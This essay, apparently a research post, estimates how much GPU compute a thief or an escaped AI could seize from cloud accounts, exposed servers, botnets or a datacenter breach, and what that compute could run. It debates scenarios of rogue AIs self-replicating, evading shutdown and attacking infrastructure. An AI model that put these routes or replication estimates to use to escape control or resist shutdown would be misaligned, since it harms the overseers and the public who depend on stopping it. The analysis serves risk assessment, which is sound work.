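If the world's capacity for agentic inference keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, as Li estimates it did in one year, a fleet of constant size would have 22% of its original share of the total after one year and about 5% after two. Defenders would also have better models. The fleet would become more useful for jobs of fixed difficulty, such as finding flaws in old software that nobody updates, and less useful for tasks that require outperforming the companies with the newest chips.

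An escaped AI that ran only its own weights would gain less from the fall in cost than a human thief would. Much of that fall comes from smaller models that match older, larger ones, and the AI could benefit from these only by handing work to a different model or training a smaller one to imitate it. Better software could make the AI's copies run faster, but a model with a trillion weights at 4 bits each would still take up 500 gigabytes.

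## How much could be held at once, and would it be enough to matter?

An attacker who used stolen cloud accounts, small GPU servers and hijacked PCs at the same time might hold about 2,700 H100e on an average day. That is the middle case in the table below, between a low case of about 44 and a high case of about 27,000. Breaking into one large owner of AI chips could add 300 to 30,000 more. There is no public record of anyone taking AI chips that way, so the table gives totals with and without such a break-in.

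| Route | Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts | H100s reached in a ten-day campaign | 8 | 300 | 3,000 | Estimate from measured logins |
| | Campaigns running at once | 1 | 5 | 10 | Guess |
| | Days before the owner ends the theft | 1 | 2 | 3 | Guess |
| | Held (H100e) | 1 | 300 | 9,000 | |
| Small GPU servers | Compute within reach (H100e) | 180 | 2,200 | 12,400 | Servers measured, chips guessed |
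| | Share that one attacker holds | 10% | 30% | 60% | Guess |
| | Held (H100e) | 18 | 660 | 7,400 | |
| Consumer devices | PCs in the botnet | 15,000 | 700,000 | 3.2 million | Counts from past botnets |
| | Share with a usable graphics card | 5% | 7.5% | 10% | Estimate from a survey |
| | Hours available per day | 8 | 8 | 8 | Guess |
| | H100e per card | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Measured (survey and specifications) |
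| | Held (H100e) | 25 | 1,750 | 10,700 | |
| Total without a large breach | | 44 | 2,700 | 27,000 | |
| One large breach | Size of the site (H100e) | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | Estimate for a real site |
| | Share taken | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Guess |
| | Held (H100e) | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 | |
| Total with a large breach | | 340 | 5,700 | 57,000 | |

The cloud figures start from the November 2026 campaign, which could have reached a few hundred H100s in ten days. Dividing that number by ten gives the chips gained per day, and multiplying the result by the number of days access lasts gives the chips held at once. At $3 an hour per chip, the high case would cost the victims about $650,000 a day, roughly as much as six or seven of the worst thefts Google has reported, all running continuously.

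The figure for compute within reach on small servers comes from the earlier estimates for Ollama and Ray. An attacker would hold only part of it, because some break-ins fail, owners remove intruders and rival criminals want the same machines. The botnet sizes are those of Sality in 2026, Qakbot and Ramnit. Qakbot's operators probably never controlled all 700,000 of its PCs at once. The large site is the size of Colossus 1, which Epoch AI now puts at about 300,000 H100e.

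Some machines could be counted under more than one route. The server figures leave out the Ollama hosts that were on telecom and home networks, about 32% of the total, because they might also be part of a PC botnet. Other Ollama hosts run on rented cloud machines, but a thief with a stolen cloud login would normally start new machines, so that overlap should be small. A few servers may run both Ollama and Ray, but nobody knows how many.

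The counts of machines are much more reliable than the conversions into chips. One of the researchers behind the Ollama scan wrote in Computer Weekly that the hosts run on commodity hardware. That description is consistent with the low value of 0.1 H100e each, but it is not a measurement. We also can't expect errors in the different rows to cancel out, because an attacker skilled enough to reach the high case on one route would probably do well on the others too.

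All these totals are averages over time, and a patient thief could briefly hold more because unused logins can stay valid for years. If the thief in the middle case saved the logins from all five campaigns and used them on the same day, they would provide 1,500 H100s for about two days, instead of a constant 300.

### What could the thief run?

Gaming cards in people's homes make up nearly two thirds of the total in the middle case, but they are no help with large models. The next table therefore counts only the cloud accounts, which provide 300 H100s in the middle case and 9,000 in the high case.

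| Use | Hardware needed | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Two linked servers with eight H100s each | Yes, up to 18 copies | Yes, hundreds of copies |
| Agents running on that model | 270–710 H100s per 1,000 agents | 400–1,100 agents | 13,000–34,000 agents |
| Fine-tuning a 72-billion-weight model | 64 H100s for three days | Possible, with interruptions | Yes |
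| A training run like Grok 4's | 73,000–146,000 H100s for 100 days | No | No |

The range for agents runs from 30 on a well-tuned server to the benchmark result of 1.4 per H200. The estimate of 18 copies depends on each stolen account being able to rent at least two servers. An account that can rent only one would have to run a smaller model, such as Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In the low case, the attacker has one server for about one day in ten and could use it for little more than a short job.

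In the middle case, the gaming cards could add about 4,000 weaker agents running at once. About 17,500 usable cards are on at any moment, and perhaps a quarter of them have the 16 gigabytes needed to hold a 27-billion-weight model. Each agent would have very little working memory.

A large breach would be more useful while it lasted. With 3,000 H100s in one data center, a thief could run 4,000 to 11,000 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, though with a better model. The thief still couldn't train a frontier model. Even 30,000 H100s running for two days could do only about 4 × 10^24 operations at 8 bits, less than 1% of the compute used to train Grok 4.

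A thief with 20,000 H100e, which is near the top of the range without a large breach, would have about 1% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. That percentage is fairly solid, because a separate calculation from the company's cloud spending, in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), gives nearly the same fleet size, 1.64 million H100e. But OpenAI had only about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023, so 20,000 would have been a fifth of its fleet then. A stolen fleet that is tiny by current standards can still be larger than what most AI companies had a few years ago.

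### Can the world keep a rogue AI away from most chips?

Much of the published argument about this goes back to *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a forum post from 31 May 2024. Segerie (2024) warned that people were paying too little attention to AIs that can copy themselves and adapt without human help, thought the world was approaching a point of no return, and called for a treaty to stop them from spreading.

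One participant in the debate under the post agreed that such AIs might be very hard to eliminate, because they could split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, as insurgents do. But the participant did not claim that the AIs could get 5% of the world's GPUs, and thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply. Today 5% would be about 2 million H100e, 35 times the highest total in the table.

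The claim about survival looks plausible too. If a cell lasts two days and tries to copy itself once an hour, only about 2% of its attempts need to succeed for it to replace itself before it is lost. Open-weight models succeeded in 13% to 33% of runs against Palisade's weak targets, but a real cell would also have to find a GPU server that no other cell had taken. The shortage of such servers would limit the number of cells, but it might not stop a population of a few dozen from lasting for months.

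A more sceptical participant thought it would be fairly easy to stop rogue AIs from paying for compute, even if nobody could stop them from making money through crime. Others doubted this, and one had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before without an identity check. Smugglers also evade US export controls on chips. Epoch AI estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world stock and more than 200 times the middle estimate of total stolen compute.

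Smuggling is an imperfect comparison, because the buyers had money, companies and a large country to hide the chips in. It still suggests that governments can keep most chips away from someone and miss enough to matter. It also suggests that buying or renting chips, perhaps with stolen money, is a better way to get a lot of compute than breaking into machines. North Korean hackers stole $600 million to $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022, according to *AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024). At $3 an hour each, that would rent 23,000 to 38,000 H100s for a year.

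Most machines on the internet have no useful AI chip, and five companies own 71% of dedicated AI chips. This weakens another commenter's suggestion that rogue AIs might end up with more compute than the AI companies, since an AI that was good at hacking could perhaps take over 90% of the internet. If an attacker took 90% of the gaming PCs on Steam with a usable card, together they would average about 1.9 million H100e, which on paper is slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But the attacker would have to control about 56 million PCs, about 17 times as many as Ramnit infected, and they still couldn't run a large model at a useful speed.

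### Would a frontier model fit on stolen servers?

The largest models need more memory than a single server has. One participant in the 2024 debate suggested a future model's weights might take 5 terabytes at 4 bits each, far too much for one server with eight H100s. But they thought 8 to 12 such servers might be enough, and ordinary data center links might be fast enough to connect them.

Another participant checked the idea with a larger model of 10 trillion weights at 8 bits each, split across 20 servers (160 H100s). For each token, the model uses a quarter of its weights and passes 32 kilobytes from one server to the next, so a link of 1 gigabyte a second can carry about 30,000 tokens a second. If half of that rate is achievable, the servers would do useful work at 20% to 25% of their theoretical speed. The participant called the link speed borderline.

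This calculation holds up fairly well. Newer models use a much smaller share of their weights for each token (3% in DeepSeek V4 Pro), so the chips would be idle more of the time, but the link could still carry the same number of tokens. With a home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, the limit would fall to about 230 tokens a second, enough for five or six agents working at the pace of those in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. A thief could run a very large model on 160 stolen H100s if they were in one data center, but not if they were scattered among homes.

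In September 2026, the computer scientist John Thickstun made the stronger claim that the best current models need massive data centers just to run, and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). The first part is too strong for a single copy. A model of Kimi K3's size needs three servers with eight H100s each, which a small company could rent. Massive data centers are necessary for serving millions of users. The second part is much closer to the truth for the machines that intruders can easily reach, since so few of them have even one H100.

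Thickstun also said that fears of an AI takeover of the internet would be more realistic if there were evidence that these models could replicate on other systems. Palisade's experiment provides some evidence of this, at least for open-weight models on weakly defended machines.

### How many copies could there be?

The scenario with the most specific numbers is Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025). It is an alternative to *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how superhuman AI might arrive. In Ånestrand's version, AIs begin copying themselves across the cloud in mid-2026, after a company releases the weights of a capable model. About 100,000 copies are running by November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. About 70% exist to make money, often for the people who launched them.

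Based on the table above, 100,000 agents on a strong open-weight model would need 27,000 to 71,000 H100s, and a million would need ten times as many. Theft could barely supply the smaller population even in the high case. Ånestrand does not depend on theft, because most of the AIs start with money from their owners and pay for more compute with what they earn. At $3 an hour per chip, each agent would have to earn $19 to $51 a day to cover its compute. Agents on a smaller model would need less compute, but would probably earn less too.

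November 2026 has passed with no public sign of 100,000 rogue copies. In October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still described full escape as hypothetical, although AIs had already broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems. The scenario was too early, but it could still turn out to be right about the limits on growth. Ånestrand came to think the models would be too large for the population to exceed a few million, and that figure assumes years of growth in the world's compute and a lot of help from people.

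An earlier set of four vignettes, from 2023, describes what a smaller population might do. In one, a model from around 2030 becomes fixated on acquiring information, so it breaks into small data centers or home computers to run thousands of copies of itself. Within a week, the copies find many software flaws and use them to disable power grids and communications before people can shut the model down.

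The author calculated that 10^18 operations a second would run 2,500 copies at the speed of human thought, which they put at about four tokens a second. That would take about 1,050 H100s, or 30% of the 3,500 that the cloud company CoreWeave was known to have in 2023. This is well under the middle total in the first table and a third of what a 1% breach of a large site would yield.

Two of the inputs need updating. Agents now work much faster than the assumed four tokens a second, so the 2,500 copies would together write only as much as about 240 of OpenAI's agents. But the author also assumed that each token would take up to 10^14 operations, and DeepSeek V4 Pro needs about 10^11, a thousandth of that. Memory now limits the number of copies more than arithmetic does. On balance, a thousand H100s in one place still seem enough to run a thousand or more fast agents.

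The vignette is less convincing about botnets. Systems engineers told the author that splitting a large model across home computers would make it about 1,000 times less efficient. The author concluded that the data center route was more likely, which fits later evidence. But the thousandfold loss applies only to a model that is too big to fit on one machine, and by 2026 small models that fit on one card had become useful enough to run.

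### Does a rogue AI have to keep up?

The more sceptical participant in the 2024 debate also argued that rogue AIs would have to operate at the edges of society while people tried to find them and shut them down. To remain important, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, with far less compute. Those that grew large enough to spend millions of dollars would attract the police.

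Stolen compute would be a small fraction of what a leading AI company has. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026, which would bring it to roughly 7 million H100e. That is about 2,600 times the middle total for stolen compute and 260 times the high total. In Ånestrand's scenario, rogue AIs likewise remain well behind the models inside AI companies, though they can fine-tune themselves and improve the software around them.

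Another participant replied that the gap would matter less if the companies slowed down. Governments might want to pause AI development, but rogue AIs would ignore the pause and could overtake everyone else. They guessed that quite powerful AIs at large might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

A rogue AI would need a very long pause to catch up by training a new model. If it could somehow pool all 27,000 H100e of the high case, matching Grok 4's training compute would take about nine months at 8-bit precision, and matching that of the largest runs of 2026 would take almost two years. With 2,700 H100e, matching Grok 4's would take more than seven years. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in lasted two weeks. A rogue AI might progress faster by finding better training methods, but it would have to test them on the same small fleet.

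To do many kinds of harm, a rogue AI only has to be better than the people defending a particular hospital, bank or water company. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and warned that a botnet of AIs could cause billions of dollars in damage. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told Ortutay that it was not hard to imagine an adversary using AI to attack critical infrastructure.

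The evidence so far suggests that such attacks need very little compute. The Toronto worm spread to most of its test network while using the equivalent of one H100. The middle case would support hundreds of agents running continuously on a strong model. RAND assumes that a leading state hacking agency puts about 100 people on a routine operation. An agent is less capable than one of those people, but a few hundred agents could still do a great deal of damage.

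If so little compute is enough, though, human criminals don't need to steal it. They can rent a few servers or buy access to a model for $60 a month, so stolen compute adds only a little to the danger from people. It matters much more for an escaped AI, which may have no money at first and nowhere else to run. One stolen server could be enough to keep it running.

The sceptical participant also noted that millions of other AIs would be doing sensitive work with permission, and some of them might be misaligned too. An AI inside a leading company could have more compute than it could ever steal outside, and could also have access to its successors' training. This seems right as a comparison of the two dangers, but it doesn't make the escaped AI harmless, and people could find the AI inside the company easier to switch off.

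On balance, the sceptics are right that stolen compute is poorly suited to building better models. But it looks adequate for running existing ones, and a few hundred capable agents that nobody could reliably shut down would be a serious problem even if they never improved.

### Would better hacking change the totals?

Rohlf, a security researcher, gave several reasons to doubt that AIs would spread by themselves. They would need particular GPUs, they could not freely inspect the systems they were attacking, and no existing model could reliably find and exploit software flaws. The last reason is out of date, because an open-weight model has since built working attacks on Firefox and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. The need for GPUs still applies, because better hacking doesn't add GPUs to machines that lack them.

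If an attacker became ten times as good at getting into cloud accounts and PCs, and took every small server within reach, the middle case would rise to 3,000 H100e from cloud accounts, 2,200 from servers and 17,500 from PCs. The total of about 23,000 would be slightly over 1% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and more than three quarters of the seized compute would come from gaming cards. The cloud figure might rise less than this, since account quotas and the shortage of spare chips would stay the same.

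A new flaw in software that many GPU owners use could let attackers seize much more compute. The specialist clouds and smaller owners had perhaps 2.3 to 3.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, and would have about 8 million now if they have grown as fast as the world total. One percent of that is 80,000 H100e, more than the highest total in the table. Rohlf points out that early internet worms sometimes reached over 10% of all machines within hours. Such worms became rarer partly because owners now install fixes sooner and machines run a wider variety of software.

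Defenders have the same AI tools as attackers, and Rohlf expects defenders to benefit more. If AI lets attackers compromise machines twice as fast and lets owners find the compromised machines in half the time, the amount of stolen compute held at once stays the same. Quotas and spending limits restrict what even a skilled attacker can use, unless the attacker gets into the systems that enforce them.

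AI will probably help some owners defend their systems much sooner than others. Ortutay notes that a company like Google can strengthen its defences, while schools, hospitals and small companies may take years to fix their software. This pattern is mildly reassuring for compute theft because the slowest owners have few AI chips, but it is much worse for other kinds of harm.

The main exception may be the specialist AI clouds, often called neoclouds, which have large numbers of chips and much smaller security teams than Google or Microsoft. MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs* reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, said neoclouds have limited cybersecurity. He expects the next AI agents that go rogue to try to take one over so that they can run more copies of themselves. Such a takeover would be the large breach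 in the table, and the 1% and 10% shares would be too low if the agents got control of the system that manages all of a neocloud's servers.
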